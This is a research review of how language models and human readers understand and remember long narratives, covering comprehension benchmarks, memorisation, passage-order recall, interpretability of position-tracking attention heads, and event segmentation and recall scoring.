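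Yu and colleagues say that 88% of the backstories require evidence from more than one part of the book. This matches the share that remains without the 94 backstories that a single detail contradicts, so it seems to include all 434 consistent ones. Including them is reasonable in principle, since nobody can be sure a backstory is consistent without considering the whole story, but a model can label a backstory consistent without checking anything.

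Three readers who had not helped with the labelling judged 100 backstories from books they knew, using the books to find evidence. They were right 82% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. Most of their disagreements with the official labels came from overlooked details, but some came from ambiguities. For example, one character in a martial arts novel would have been about 120 years old if his backstory were true, and the annotators could not easily agree on whether that was too old for a master fighter.

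On the same 100 backstories, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 69% of the time with no text from the book and 63% with passages from it. These scores don't show that it reads novels badly, because it never received a whole novel. The novels average 408,000 tokens, and in the main tests the models got at most 20,000 tokens of retrieved passages, or about 5% of a typical book, while the human readers could look anywhere in the book.

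A model can't recall PRELUDE's answers from training, but it may still recall the novels, several of which are famous. A model that learned the contents of *The Count of Monte Cristo* in training could judge Faria's backstory without the text in its prompt.

### How much models score from memory

Yu and colleagues compared their test with earlier ones by giving GPT-4o roughly 100 questions from each, with and without passages from the text. A search program chose the passages using both the question and the correct answer. The table gives the scores in percent.

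| Test | Guessing | No text | Best single passage | 20 passages | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 7.1 | 36.1 | 32.9 | 35.9 | 64.3 |
| NoCha, public part | 50.0 | 80.2 | 57.4 | 73.8 | 97.0 |
| PRELUDE | 50.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 | 59.0 | 82.0 |

On NarrativeQA, GPT-4o did as well with no text as with 20 passages, so it could have been answering from memory in every condition. The small difference between one passage and 20 therefore may not mean that most questions need only one. Memory helped least on PRELUDE, where GPT-4o was barely better than guessing.

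The public part of NoCha is the clearest example of a nearly solved test. Yu and colleagues described it in August 2025 as "largely conquered" by language models. But its claims are about classic novels that are out of copyright, and in their comparison GPT-4o got 80% of single claims right without being given the text of the books. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can follow a long story. The private claims about recent books are a better test, as long as the model's training data predates the books.

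A model that has never seen a novel's text can still learn its main events from reviews and summaries. Questions about small details are harder to contaminate this way because reviewers rarely mention them. But people forget small details first, so a test made only of such questions would reward a kind of memory that readers don't have.

### What existing tests leave out

All four tests mostly concern what happens in the story and to whom. In *NARRABENCH*, Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper (2025) listed fifty tasks involved in understanding a narrative and compared them with 78 existing benchmarks. They estimated that the benchmarks covered only about 27% of the tasks well. Half of the benchmarks had no available data and were dropped from the comparison, so the true figure may be higher. The researchers also chose the fifty tasks themselves from literary theory, and nobody has measured how much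 each one matters for comprehension.

Nineteen of the benchmarks with available data tested the story's content, such as its characters and plot. Five tested how the narration arranges events in time and reveals information, another five tested the story's context, such as its genre and the author's intentions, and only two tested the narrator's perspective and style. Hamilton and colleagues found almost nothing on how a story creates suspense, curiosity or surprise. This is a serious omission for detective novels, because a model could label every claim about *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* correctly without indicating that the solution is surprising.

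They also found no ready-made benchmark for events and the causal relations between them. This is odd because causal networks are central to psychologists' accounts of how people understand stories. One difficulty is that careful readers can disagree about causes, while all but two of the benchmarks are built on the assumption that each question has one right answer.

Researchers could handle such questions by asking many readers and comparing the model's answers with the full range of the readers' answers. If 60% of readers of Marta's story blamed Viktor's death on Paul's return and 40% thought Viktor would have died anyway, a model that gave both readings would be closer to the readers than one that gave only the more popular answer. Hamilton and colleagues note that this kind of scoring exists but nobody has yet applied it to narrative.

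*LitVISTA* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how difficult it is to write an answer key for judgments about narrative. Annotators read chapters of about 10,000 tokens and labelled each event according to whether it moved the story forward, elaborated on something, or paused the story for effect. Two annotators working independently reached a consistency of only 0.49, and a second pair later settled the disagreements. When models were given the events and asked to label them, GPT-5.2 scored 0.40 out of 1 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.29. These scores look very poor for models that were recent when the paper appeared in January 2026, but a label that differs from the key counts as an error whether the model misunderstood the chapter or read it in another defensible way.

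Reader reviews make it possible to test models without an answer key. For *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, Yang and Jin (2025) collected 600 novels published since the start of 2024, averaging 121,000 tokens, with ratings and 340,000 reviews from Goodreads. They tested whether models ranked the books as readers did. The model that matched readers best was a small one they had trained on reviews of other books, which worked from summaries and a few excerpts. This test measures taste more than comprehension, since predicting whether people will like a novel evidently doesn't require reading all of it.

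### Removing narrative representations from a model

Question-and-answer tests measure only a model's answers. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (October 2026) looked for the parts of a model that respond to stories and switched them off. They used three small models, GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and short passages with a median length of 104 words. Each passage had ratings for how strongly it featured characters who act and feel, a clear sequence of events, and a vivid world.

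The researchers recorded the models' internal activity on these passages. They got the best results with sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a layer's representation into many separate features. They selected the features whose activity rose with the ratings, set them to zero, and compared the effect with zeroing the same number of random features.

Removing the narrative features made all three models worse at predicting text, and the more story-like the text was, the more their predictions worsened. It also changed what the two larger models wrote. In Llama's original story about repairing a bicycle, the narrator swerved to avoid a car and fell off. After the researchers removed the features most closely linked to characters, Llama wrote general advice on bicycle repair.

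The result most relevant to comprehension came from a test in which the model read a four-sentence story and chose the sensible ending. In English, removing the narrative features lowered Gemma's accuracy by 9.1 percentage points more than removing random features did, and Llama's by 6.4 points more. Accuracy on elementary science questions did not fall comparably, so the removal had not simply damaged the models in general. In Russian, Chinese and Hindi, the narrative features mattered for Gemma but not clearly for Llama. The researchers also expected the features to contribute to made-up facts, on the theory that a model invents things by telling a plausible story, but those results were mixed.

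This is better evidence than a correlation, because it shows that the models used something in these features to complete stories, but it's less clear what they used. The automatic descriptions of many features mention punctuation and sentence endings, which differ between stories and other texts for reasons unrelated to plot. Removing the features linked to characters also disrupted the sequence of events more than removing the features linked to events did, so the three aspects of narrative aren't neatly separated in the model. And nobody knows whether the same features would matter for a novel, since a four-sentence story doesn't require anyone to remember a clue for 300 pages.

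### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Models often justify a right answer with something false. Three NoCha researchers checked models' explanations for books they had read. Of the claims each model labelled correctly, between 17% (Claude 3 Opus) and 66% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) had a faulty explanation. In one case, GPT-4o correctly rejected a claim about who had helped a character dispose of a body, but supported its answer with a quotation that included a sentence that isn't in the book.

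Yu and colleagues made a similar check on PRELUDE. When they required both the label and the reasoning to be right, the human readers' accuracy fell only slightly, from 82% to 79%. The best system on this stricter measure scored 51%, down from 63%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from about 69% to 43%.

Asking for reasons therefore makes a test much harder to pass by luck. But a good explanation doesn't show how the model found the answer, because the explanation is just more text the model has produced. The model could recall the answer from a review and then search the book for a supporting passage. People do something similar when they remember who the murderer was and reconstruct the clues afterwards, so even if a model and a person gave the same explanation, they might not have read the book in the same way.

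The human baselines also can't show whether a model understands a novel as people do. They come from small groups, and researchers use them as a single score for a model to reach. If readers mostly missed questions about minor characters they had met 300 pages earlier, and a model mostly missed questions about what one character believes about another, both could still score 90%. To tell whether their understanding is similar, researchers would need to know which questions the readers got wrong and what they answered instead.

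## Memory for the order of passages in a novel

In 2024, Pink and colleagues collected a larger set of human answers from 155 readers of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. In their test, the Sequence Order Recall Task (SORT), a person or a model sees two passages from a text and picks the one that came first. Researchers have since tested language models on many of the same pairs, with the entire novel in the prompt. This is the most direct comparison so far between models and people who have read a whole book.

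Psychologists use tasks of this kind to study episodic memory, which is memory of particular experiences and of when and where they happened. A reader who remembers meeting one suspect before another is using episodic memory, whereas knowing that Hercule Poirot is Belgian is semantic memory, or general knowledge. Most benchmarks for language models test knowledge of facts, and Pink and colleagues wanted one that depended on when the reader or model had read something.

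### Two passages and one question

To make a SORT question, researchers take a text and choose a passage length of $L$ words and two starting positions, $t_j$ and $t_k$, such that

$$t_j + L \le t_k$$

This keeps the passages from overlapping. The researchers then label the passages A and B at random, and the reader or model has to decide whether $t_A < t_B$. Guessing, or always answering A, gives the right answer about half the time. The correct answer is never in dispute, and nobody has to write questions or an answer key by hand, so researchers can generate thousands of questions from any text.

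In a sample trial from the 2024 paper, passage A is "Mademoiselle, it is of no importance what I think," and passage B is "I saw the reflection of that thought in Poirot's next question." The answer is B. Neither line shows where it falls in the story, so a person who hasn't read the novel could only guess. The real passages were longer, at 20 or 50 words, and each began with a new sentence. Pink and colleagues also removed the chapter titles.

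They used the method to build Book-SORT, a set of about 36,000 pairs from nine books. Seven of the books are novels, including a comedy by P. G. Wodehouse and a Hardy Boys mystery. The other two are a physics book by Arthur Eddington and a 9,273-word essay on the English language.

Pink and colleagues drew most of these pairs from excerpts of 250 to 20,000 words so that they could put each excerpt in a model's prompt. These pairs therefore don't test memory for a whole book. The sample record in *Dataset Card for BookSORT* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2024) has a 250-word excerpt from the Christie novel and two 20-word passages 12 words apart. For the human experiment, they took a separate set of 540 pairs from the whole novel.

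### Readers who had just finished the book

Few people will read a 300-page novel for an experiment, so Pink and colleagues invited members of Goodreads, a website where readers record and review books, who had recently finished *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. Participants entered a lottery for a bookshop gift card, worth $12 an hour on average. Each judged only about ten pairs of passages, because repeated attempts to remember a book can interfere with one another, and then answered four simple questions about the plot. The researchers kept the answers of people who got at least three of these right and had finished the book within the past 30 days. The average time since finishing it was 7.5 days.

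The participants had read the novel as people normally do, over several sittings and for pleasure, but the researchers did not control how they read it. Some listened to an audiobook, and the rules allowed people who had read the novel before. Goodreads members who volunteer for a survey about a 1926 detective story are probably also keener readers than most.

Participants still found the task hard. They were right 64% of the time with 50-word passages and 56% with 20-word passages, and did reliably better than chance only when the passages were more than about 4,000 words apart. The 2024 paper's introduction gives their best accuracy as up to 70%, but its detailed results include a peak of 76%, for 50-word passages more than 25,000 words apart.

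A person can follow a detective novel well enough to answer questions about its plot, yet a week later do little better than chance at judging which of two nearby passages came first. Longer passages probably help because readers who have forgotten the exact words must recognise the scene before they can place it, and 20 words of dialogue are often too few to identify a scene.

### What models could do in 2024

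Pink and colleagues tested 11 models, which much stronger ones have since replaced. They gave the models access to the books in several ways:

| What the model had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No text from the book | 49–57% |
| An excerpt of 250 to 2,500 words containing both passages | 56–95% |
| An excerpt of 10,000 or 20,000 words containing both passages | 56–79% |
| Two short extracts found by a search program | 55–67% |
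| Further training on the books, with no text in the prompt | no significant gain |

The first row shows how well models ordered the passages without the books. They did slightly better than chance on passages that were very close together or very far apart, but none reached 60% overall, so common sense is not enough to do the task well.

With a short excerpt in the prompt, nine of the ten models tested this way were at least 77% accurate. Accuracy fell as the excerpts got longer, even when they fitted easily into the context window. The best model, Mixtral 8x22B, dropped from 95% to 79%. For excerpts of the same length, models did better when the passages were further apart, as people did.

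The search program worked on extracts of about 180 words. For each question, it found the two that best matched the passages and put the closest match first, so the results did not show their order in the book, which was what the question asked about. When Pink and colleagues looked only at cases in which the program had found the right extracts and presented them in book order, one small model, Llama 3 8B, reached about 90% accuracy.

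The fine-tuning result is the most interesting of these because it tests memory stored in the model's parameters, and the human readers also had to rely on memory. The researchers trained two small models on the nine books and 3,500 unrelated examples of following instructions, and trained comparison models on the instructions alone. Training on the books made the models better at predicting the words of the passages, so they had learned something about the text, but it did not make them significantly more accurate at ordering the passages. The probability they gave to the right answer, a finer measure than accuracy, did rise slightly, but this may have come from training on longer texts of any kind.

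Pink and colleagues conclude that parametric memory in current transformers supports semantic but not episodic memory. Two small models and one training method are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. The models saw the books in separate 5,000-word chunks, and only chapter headings and the content itself indicated the order of the chunks. A person who read a novel's chapters in random order might also struggle to tell which passage came first.

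### The whole novel in the prompt

By 2025, small open models could process the complete novel, which is about 94,000 tokens long. Pink, Saxena and Toneva (2025), in *Evaluating Models of Naturalistic Episodic Memory*, gave it to Llama 3.1 8B and asked about 296 of the passage pairs that people had judged. The model's accuracy at different distances between passages was close to that of the human readers.

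They also tested EM-LLM, a modified version based on human episodic memory. EM-LLM divides the text into episodes, starting a new one where the model fails to predict the next word, and later retrieves a few that seem relevant instead of attending to the whole book. On the whole novel, it did no better than chance, so it matched people less well than the unmodified model. This was true even when it retrieved the right episodes, probably because they carried no record of when they had occurred.

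*Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* extended the comparison to Llama 3.1 70B in 2026. The researchers showed the models each pair of passages in both orders and counted an answer as correct if the right label had a higher average probability than the wrong one. Both models were near chance for passages close together and reached at least 70% for those far apart. The smaller model did not differ significantly from people at any distance. The larger one did better than people when the passages were 16,000 to 24,000 words apart.

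The 2026 study further analyses the 2024 experiment and does not repeat it with new readers, although the paper describes its 990 judgements by 97 readers as a new dataset. Pink and colleagues had already used 990 judgements by 97 readers in 2025, and identified them as the part of the 2024 data with 50-word passages. This is consistent with the original totals of 1,570 judgements by 155 readers, which would leave 580 judgements by 58 readers, or ten each, for the 20-word passages.

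It also doesn't cover the full length of the book. The passages in these pairs are at most about 34,000 words apart in a novel of 69,720 words, so readers never had to compare something from the opening chapters with something from the solution.

### How close the match is

The human accuracies are quite uncertain. If readers get a proportion $p$ of $n$ independent judgements right, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

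$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 judgements, the 95% confidence interval extends about 9 percentage points either side of an accuracy of 64%, and about 10 points either side of 50%. The 2025 analysis divided the 990 judgements into eight ranges of distance, or roughly 124 per range. Each reader contributed about ten judgements, so the judgements aren't fully independent and the real intervals may be wider.

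The models' accuracies are even less certain, because each model gave only one scored answer per pair, or about 37 per range. For a model that gets 70% right, the margin of error is about 15 points. Given the error in both people's and models' accuracies, a difference of up to about 17 points between them in one range could easily fail to reach significance. The reported lack of a significant difference between people and the smaller model therefore doesn't show that the two are equally accurate.

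Nor is it surprising that accuracy rises with distance, since almost any imprecise memory would produce this pattern. Suppose that a reader has a rough sense of where each passage stood in the book, with random errors that follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. For two passages $d$ words apart, the probability of ordering them correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

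where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. If $\sigma$ is 30,000 words, accuracy is 51% at a distance of 1,000 words, 59% at 10,000 and 76% at 30,000. That is close to what the readers achieved. A reader who remembered only whether a passage came from the discovery of the body, the interviews or the solution would also do well on distant passages and badly on close ones. The two readers would have quite different memories but similar accuracy curves.

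The match also depends on the choice of model. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and models of that period lost accuracy as their prompts got longer. A model that could reliably find both passages in its prompt would get nearly every pair right, and so would resemble people less.

A stricter comparison would check whether people and models find the same pairs difficult. The 2026 paper says that agreement on individual pairs still needs work. It suggests letting a model judge several pairs in the same prompt, as each person did in one sitting, instead of starting afresh for every question. The comparison also needs more human data. With 990 judgements of 296 pairs, each pair has about three answers on average, too few to distinguish a pair that 50% of readers would get right from one that 80% would. Asking 30 readers about each of 50 pairs would make the comparison much more informative and would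 take 1,500 judgements, about as many as the 2024 experiment collected.

### How the models keep track of position

The 2026 study's main contribution is to explain how the models do the task. Each layer of a transformer contains many attention units that run in parallel, called attention heads. Each head stores its own list of numbers for every token of the book, and its output $o$ for a later token is a weighted sum of those lists.

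The researchers suspected that some of the stored lists contained a signal that changed steadily from the beginning of a text to its end. To look for it without interference from a plot, they gave the models 60,000 random English nouns, cut these into 1,200 passages of 50 words, and averaged each head's stored lists over each passage. They used principal component analysis to find the direction $u$ along which the passages differed most. Multiplying a passage's averaged list by $u$ gives a single number. If $u$ tracks position, sorting the passages by this number should put them in their original order.

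The researchers used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure the agreement. It is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so it is 1 for a perfect ordering, 0 for one unrelated to the true order, and −1 for a reversed one. They then applied the directions, unchanged, to five other texts: a transcript of a House of Commons sitting in September 2025 and four shuffled versions of the Christie novel. Directions learned from random nouns also put the passages of these texts roughly in order, so the directions could not have depended on the nouns.

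Many heads stored some information about position, but the task also requires the model to retrieve it. When the question repeats a passage from the book, a head would have to attend to the passage's original location and retrieve the position signal stored there. The heads that stood out for doing this were head 11 in layer 8 of the smaller model and head 21 in layer 14 of the larger. While processing the passages in the question, the smaller model's head placed 64% of its attention on their original locations in the book, and the larger model's head placed 39%.

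If the signal ran from 0 on the first page to 1 on the last, a head that returned 0.31 for passage A and 0.74 for passage B would place A first. If it returned 0.31 and 0.32, a little noise could reverse the order, which would explain why models do badly on passages that are close together. The researchers did not trace how later layers compare the two numbers.

The position signal does not simply come from rotary position encoding, the models' built-in method of marking word order. Rotary encoding affects the attention weights but adds nothing to the stored lists, so a head can't copy a position from it directly. When the researchers switched rotary encoding off in the smaller model, the signal became stronger. An untrained version of that model had hardly any signal, with or without rotary encoding, so the model seems to have learned the signal in training.

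To test whether the models actually used the signal, the researchers changed it while the model processed the two passages in the question. They replaced the head's output $o$ with

$$o' = o + (\alpha - 1)(o \cdot u)\,u$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 changes nothing, setting it to 0 removes the position signal, and setting it above 1 amplifies the signal. The rest of the head's output stays the same, and so does everything the model stored while reading the book.

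Removing the signal lowered accuracy by 10 to 15 points in both models, to near chance. The researchers repeated the removal for every head in the smaller model, and accuracy fell significantly only for this one. They tested 180 heads in the larger model, and removing the corresponding direction from some of the others raised accuracy, perhaps because those signals interfered with the useful one. Multiplying the signal by 1.75 raised the smaller model's accuracy by up to 9 points. The information was therefore already in the model, but it normally had too little influence on the answer.

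This is strong evidence for these two models. The researchers also found a single dominant head in each of two models from other developers, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, using texts of only 8,000 tokens. Removing that head lowered accuracy from 60% to 50% in Mistral 7B and from 65% to 60% in Qwen2.5 7B.

In another small experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had to put four passages from *The Picture of Dorian Gray* in order. With a 25,000-word excerpt, removing the head's contribution reduced $\tau$ from 0.31 to 0.11. With a 500-word excerpt, $\tau$ fell only from 0.63 to 0.54, so the model probably has other ways to order passages over short distances.

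### A novel without a plot

A position signal might be only part of the explanation, because a model could also work out the order from the story. For example, an interview about a murder has to come after the murder. To test this, the researchers cut *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* into blocks of four sentences and shuffled the blocks to make four new versions. They drew 600 new pairs of passages from each version and asked the same two models which passage came first in the shuffled text.

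The models did about as well on the shuffled novel as on the original, with no significant difference at any distance, and they still did better on passages that were further apart. This suggests that they did not need the plot. Each block of four sentences is perhaps 60 words long, so shuffling the blocks keeps bits of conversation intact but destroys the order of events in the investigation. An interview about the murder is as likely to come before the murder as after it.

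The models might still have used the plot to work out the order of passages when it was available, but the removal experiment makes it unlikely that this helped much. The researchers removed the position signal while the models answered questions about the original novel, with its plot in order, and accuracy still fell to near chance. If the models had also been working out the order from the story, they should have kept more of their accuracy.

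The shuffled books also address the concern that the models had memorised the novel in training, since these versions are very unlikely to have been in any training data.

This is a serious problem for using SORT as a test of comprehension. A model can get the same score on a text with no story to understand, so its score on the real novel is poor evidence that it has built a situation model. SORT measures memory that might help with understanding a long book, for example by keeping track of who knew what at which point, but the 2026 study did not test whether the models use the position signal for anything except ordering passages.

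### Whether people use the plot

Nobody has tested people on the shuffled novel. The researchers considered it infeasible, and probably few Goodreads members would finish it. We therefore don't know whether people would remain accurate after the shuffling, as the models did.

According to models of memory that go back at least to 2002, people store each experience together with a mental context that drifts slowly over time, and recalling the experience brings back some of that context. A person could then judge which of two events came first by comparing their contexts. The attention head does something similar, so the researchers call its function "temporal context reinstatement" and present it as a mechanism the brain might also use.

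Experiments with stories told out of order suggest that people depend heavily on the plot when recalling them. Antony, Lozano and colleagues (2024), in *Causal and Chronological Relationships Predict Memory Organization for Nonlinear Narratives*, had people watch *Memento*, a film that presents part of its story in reverse, and then recount it. In moving from one scene to the next, people tended to follow causes and the order of events in the story more than the order in which they had seen the scenes, even when asked to recall the film in the order shown. The viewing order still had a slight influence, and Antony and colleagues conclude that time is a weak signal when a stronger structure is available.

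*'Memento' Memory*, a conference abstract by Antony, Lozano and colleagues (2024), compared people who recalled the film freely, in the order shown, or in the order the events happened. Instructions to use a particular order shifted recall modestly towards it, but all three groups mostly followed the order of events.

Recounting a film differs from choosing between two passages because a person telling a story has reason to make it coherent. Frisoni, Tosoni and Sestieri (2024), in *Searching for Linearity*, used a task closer to SORT. They showed 20 people a film in its normal order and 30 people a scrambled version, then asked them to mark on a timeline when several short clips had appeared. People who had seen the scrambled version misplaced clips toward their proper place in the story. For example, if a scene from late in the story had appeared early in the film, they tended to put it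 too late. Their errors were larger for scenes shown further from their proper place.

The closest experiment to having people read a shuffled book is in a master's thesis, *Scrambled Narratives and Changes in Memory Composition Over Time* (Fisher, 2025). Fisher divided Ken Liu's "The Paper Menagerie", a 4,911-word story about a boy and his Chinese mother, into 26 events and shuffled them into an order uncorrelated with the original. In the main experiment, 201 people read the shuffled story without knowing that a memory test would follow. Different groups then tried to put descriptions of the events in the order they had read them, either immediately or one, two, three or seven days later.

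After longer delays, people's answers became less like the order they had read and more like the original order, which they had never seen. The Goodreads members took their test an average of 7.5 days after finishing the novel, so their memories may have changed in the same way. With an ordinary novel, this would help them, because the right answer in SORT usually matches the order of events in the story. *Role of sparse episodic information in the progressive construction of event time* likewise argues that people use their knowledge of how stories unfold in time to work out when a scene occurred.

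None of this shows that people lack a position signal. In all these experiments, people could still piece together the original story, since Fisher's events averaged 190 words and each came with a short description. If a novel were shuffled every four sentences, readers would have no coherent order to drift towards and might rely on whatever sense of time they had. But the Goodreads readers probably used the plot at least partly, while the two Llama models apparently did not.

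Researchers could test this with Fisher's story. In a random shuffle of 26 events, the order on the page differs from the order of the story for about half of the 325 possible pairs. Researchers could put the shuffled story in a model's prompt and ask which event in each of those pairs came first on the page. A model that relies on its position signal should usually be right, while people tested after a week should often choose the event that came first in the original story.

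## Event boundaries, recall and reading times

In the Sequence Order Recall Task, people who have finished a book answer questions about two passages at a time. Psychologists also ask people to mark where one event in a story ends and the next begins, have them retell the story in their own words, and time how long they spend on each word. Researchers have used language models with all three measures. Most of the stories take half an hour or less to read or hear, but one set of reading times covers a complete Agatha Christie novel.

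### Why people divide stories into events

Zacks, Speer and colleagues (2007), in *Event Perception*, proposed event segmentation theory to explain why people perceive continuous activity as a series of separate events. In this theory, people use an event model, a working-memory representation of what is happening now, to predict what will happen next. The model stays the same while the predictions are good. When the predictions start to fail, people update the model and perceive an event boundary.

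For example, someone watching a man scrape dirty plates can easily predict that he will scrape the next one. After the last plate, his next action is harder to predict, so the watcher perceives a boundary. Zacks and colleagues think this happens on several timescales at once, with a small boundary after each plate and a larger one at the end of the washing-up.

In a story, an event model is much like a situation model. In the story of Marta's boat, the sentence "A month later, their neighbour Viktor fell ill" introduces a new time and a new character. A reader who has just learned that Marta bought bread could not have predicted it. *Segmentation in Reading and Film Comprehension* (2009) reports that changes in the situation strongly influence where people perceive boundaries.

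Psychologists disagree about whether a boundary requires a failed prediction. Zogaj, Bader and Mecklinger (2026), in *How the brain segments experience*, describe experiments in which readers updated their situation models even when the text had prepared them for the change. It is also unclear how much of an event model people replace at a boundary. Smith, Zacks and Reagh (2025), in *Events in the stream of behavior*, say there is evidence both that people update single details as they change and that they build an entirely new event model.

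Boundaries may also affect memory. Zogaj and colleagues played very short stories to 40 German speakers. In one, a character who had just borrowed books from a library started either reading or shopping. The listeners later recognised the word for the activity better when it was unexpected, as shopping was. This may be because the unexpected activity began a new event, but the word may instead have been memorable because it made no sense in the story. Other people had rated the stories with unexpected activities as incoherent, averaging 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 4.

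### Comparing boundaries from people and models

Researchers usually measure where people perceive event boundaries by asking them to press a key whenever one meaningful unit ends and another begins. The task has no right answer, and people's responses vary widely. Michelmann, Norman and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans*, used data from 205 people who had listened twice to "Pieman", a true story of 1,137 words. On the first hearing, one person marked 3 boundaries and another marked 86. The researchers therefore defined the consensus boundaries as the moments when unusually many people pressed the key. They found 19 on the first hearing and 20 on the second.

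Michelmann, Toneva and colleagues asked GPT-3 to copy the same story word for word and start a new line whenever one event ended. They compared its boundaries with the consensus by Hamming distance, here the share of gaps between sentences where only one of them has a boundary. For example, if the consensus had a boundary at the second of four gaps and GPT-3 had boundaries at the second and third, they would differ at one gap in four, a distance of 0.25.

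GPT-3 marked 23 boundaries in "Pieman". They were closer to the consensus than randomly reordered boundaries would usually be. The same was true for two longer stories, although some repeat runs fell just short of significance. GPT-3 was also closer to the consensus than the average listener, and the difference was clear when listeners were hearing the story for the first time. When asked for "long" events, GPT-3 marked fewer boundaries and came even closer to the consensus.

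The comparison with individual listeners is less impressive than it sounds. The published distances for "Pieman" imply that the story has 94 gaps between sentences. A person who marked no boundaries at all would disagree with the consensus only at its own 19 or 20 boundaries, which gives the last row of this table:

| Boundaries in "Pieman" | Distance from consensus, first hearing | Second hearing |
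|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.255 | 0.245 |
| GPT-3, asked for long events | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| Average listener | 0.281 | 0.252 |
| None | 0.202 | 0.213 |

Someone who marked no boundaries would have scored better than the average listener, because Hamming distance heavily penalises people who mark many. The comparison with random orders doesn't have this problem, since shuffling keeps the number of boundaries the same. The published figures also imply that GPT-3 matched 9 of the 19 consensus boundaries from the first hearing, whereas random placement would match about 5. The agreement is real, but GPT-3 still missed more than half of the consensus boundaries.

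*Event segmentation applications in large language model enabled automated recall assessments* (Panela, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) used a better measure and had people read the text instead of listening to it. Twenty people read three extracts of about 1,500 words from Trevor Noah's memoir *Born a Crime* and drew a line wherever a large event ended. The researchers gave each word a 1 if a line came just before it and a 0 otherwise, then correlated each person's series with the average of everyone else's. They ran GPT-4 and LLaMA 3.0 on each extract 20 times, so that each run could be treated as a participant.

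People's event boundaries generally agreed better with GPT-4's than with other people's, provided that the researchers kept the randomness of GPT-4's output low. This wasn't true of LLaMA 3.0, which marked too many boundaries. In a second experiment, 11 new readers were confident that GPT-4's boundaries were real, but were on average undecided about places the researchers had marked in the middle of GPT-4's events.

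GPT-4 can agree with people better than they agree with one another because its runs are so consistent. Its event boundaries are a good estimate of where a group of readers will mostly put theirs, but no group of 20 readers would agree as closely as 20 runs of GPT-4 did. Michelmann and colleagues write that differences between people may be informative and that human data remain the standard.

Shahzaib, Farooq and colleagues (2026) regard human boundaries as too subjective to serve as a standard. In *Classification of decomposed neural data in memory networks and LLM-based stimuli processing*, they instead had five chatbots divide four spoken stories into scenes, and kept the scenes that at least two chatbots had in common. Using several chatbots may reduce the effect of one model's quirks, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them share. The researchers also gave the chatbots the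 questions that listeners would answer and required scenes of 45 to 120 seconds, so the scenes partly reflect the questions and the length limits.

Boundaries show that a reader has noticed a change in the situation, but not that the reader knows how the new situation relates to the old one. In Marta's story, the boundary before "A month later" is easy to mark, but understanding the story requires connecting the putty before it with the leak after it. A reader who missed that connection could still put every boundary in the right place.

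### Matching a retelling to a story

People retelling a story must choose what to include, so they reveal more about how they understood it. But no two people use the same words, and scoring retellings by hand takes a long time. Panela and colleagues automated the scoring with the event boundaries GPT-4 had found. Their participants marked each extract from *Born a Crime*, then retold it aloud. GPT-4 also divided the transcript of each retelling into events, and another model converted every event into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The researchers then correlated the embedding of each event in the extract with that of each event in the retelling.

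Suppose that a reader retells Marta's story in three sentences. The correlations might look like this:

| Event in the story | "A man went for a doctor, but his boat leaked and he turned back." | "The sick neighbour died." | "The widow called him a coward." | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta damages the boat and hides it | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Paul sets out for the doctor and turns back | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
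| Viktor dies and Hanna blames Paul | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Each event's score is its best match, and the retelling's score is the average of these, 0.60. The score in the first row is correctly low, since the reader left Marta out, but it is above zero because the first sentence of the retelling also mentions a damaged boat.

The method handles mistakes poorly. If the reader had added that Paul cracked the hull himself, the score for the first event would probably have gone up, because the sentence would be about cracking a boat's hull. Yet that reader would have misunderstood the story more than one who didn't mention the crack.

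Panela and colleagues compared the automatic scores with those of two trained raters, who judged how well each retelling covered each event. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.64, depending on the embedding model. That is good enough to compare groups of readers, but not to decide whether a particular reader remembered a particular event.

Georgiou, Can and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale study of human memory for meaningful narratives*, asked GPT-4 directly which clauses of a story each retelling contained, instead of using embeddings. They checked it on 30 retellings that three of them had also scored by hand. The share of people who recalled each clause, as scored by GPT-4, correlated at 0.94 with the share from the human scoring. This doesn't show that their method is much better, because averaging over 30 people before comparing cancels out many individual errors.

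Researchers can also compare two people's retellings, which avoids treating one version as correct. Kim, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Natural language processing captures memory content associated with shared neural patterns*, analysed fMRI recordings of 24 people who watched two 16.5-minute cartoons and then described them from memory. They used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to represent each person's description of each event as a mixture of topics.

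Pairs of people who described an event more similarly from memory also had more similar patterns of brain activity, both while watching the event and while recalling it. The link was strongest in parts of the default mode network, a set of brain regions that respond to meaning built up over long stretches of a story.

It is less clear that these were differences in understanding. Many of the topics consisted largely of character and place names, so two people could have similar topics because they mentioned the same characters, even if they disagreed about what those characters wanted. The analysis also left out events that either person in a pair had forgotten.

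### Longer stories and shorter summaries

Georgiou and colleagues studied how recall changes with story length. They used eight accounts of personal experiences, from 18 to 130 clauses long. A language model wrote most of them in imitation of real accounts. About 100 people retold each story, and about 100 others took a recognition test, judging whether particular clauses had appeared in the story.

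Some people say yes to a clause they don't remember, so the researchers corrected for guessing. If people recognise a share $P_h$ of the real clauses and wrongly accept a share $P_f$ of the invented ones, the estimated share of the story in memory is

$$\frac{M}{L} = \frac{P_h - P_f}{1 - P_f}$$

where $L$ is the number of clauses in the story and $M$ the number remembered. If people accepted 80% of the real clauses and 20% of the invented ones, they would have remembered about 75% of the story.

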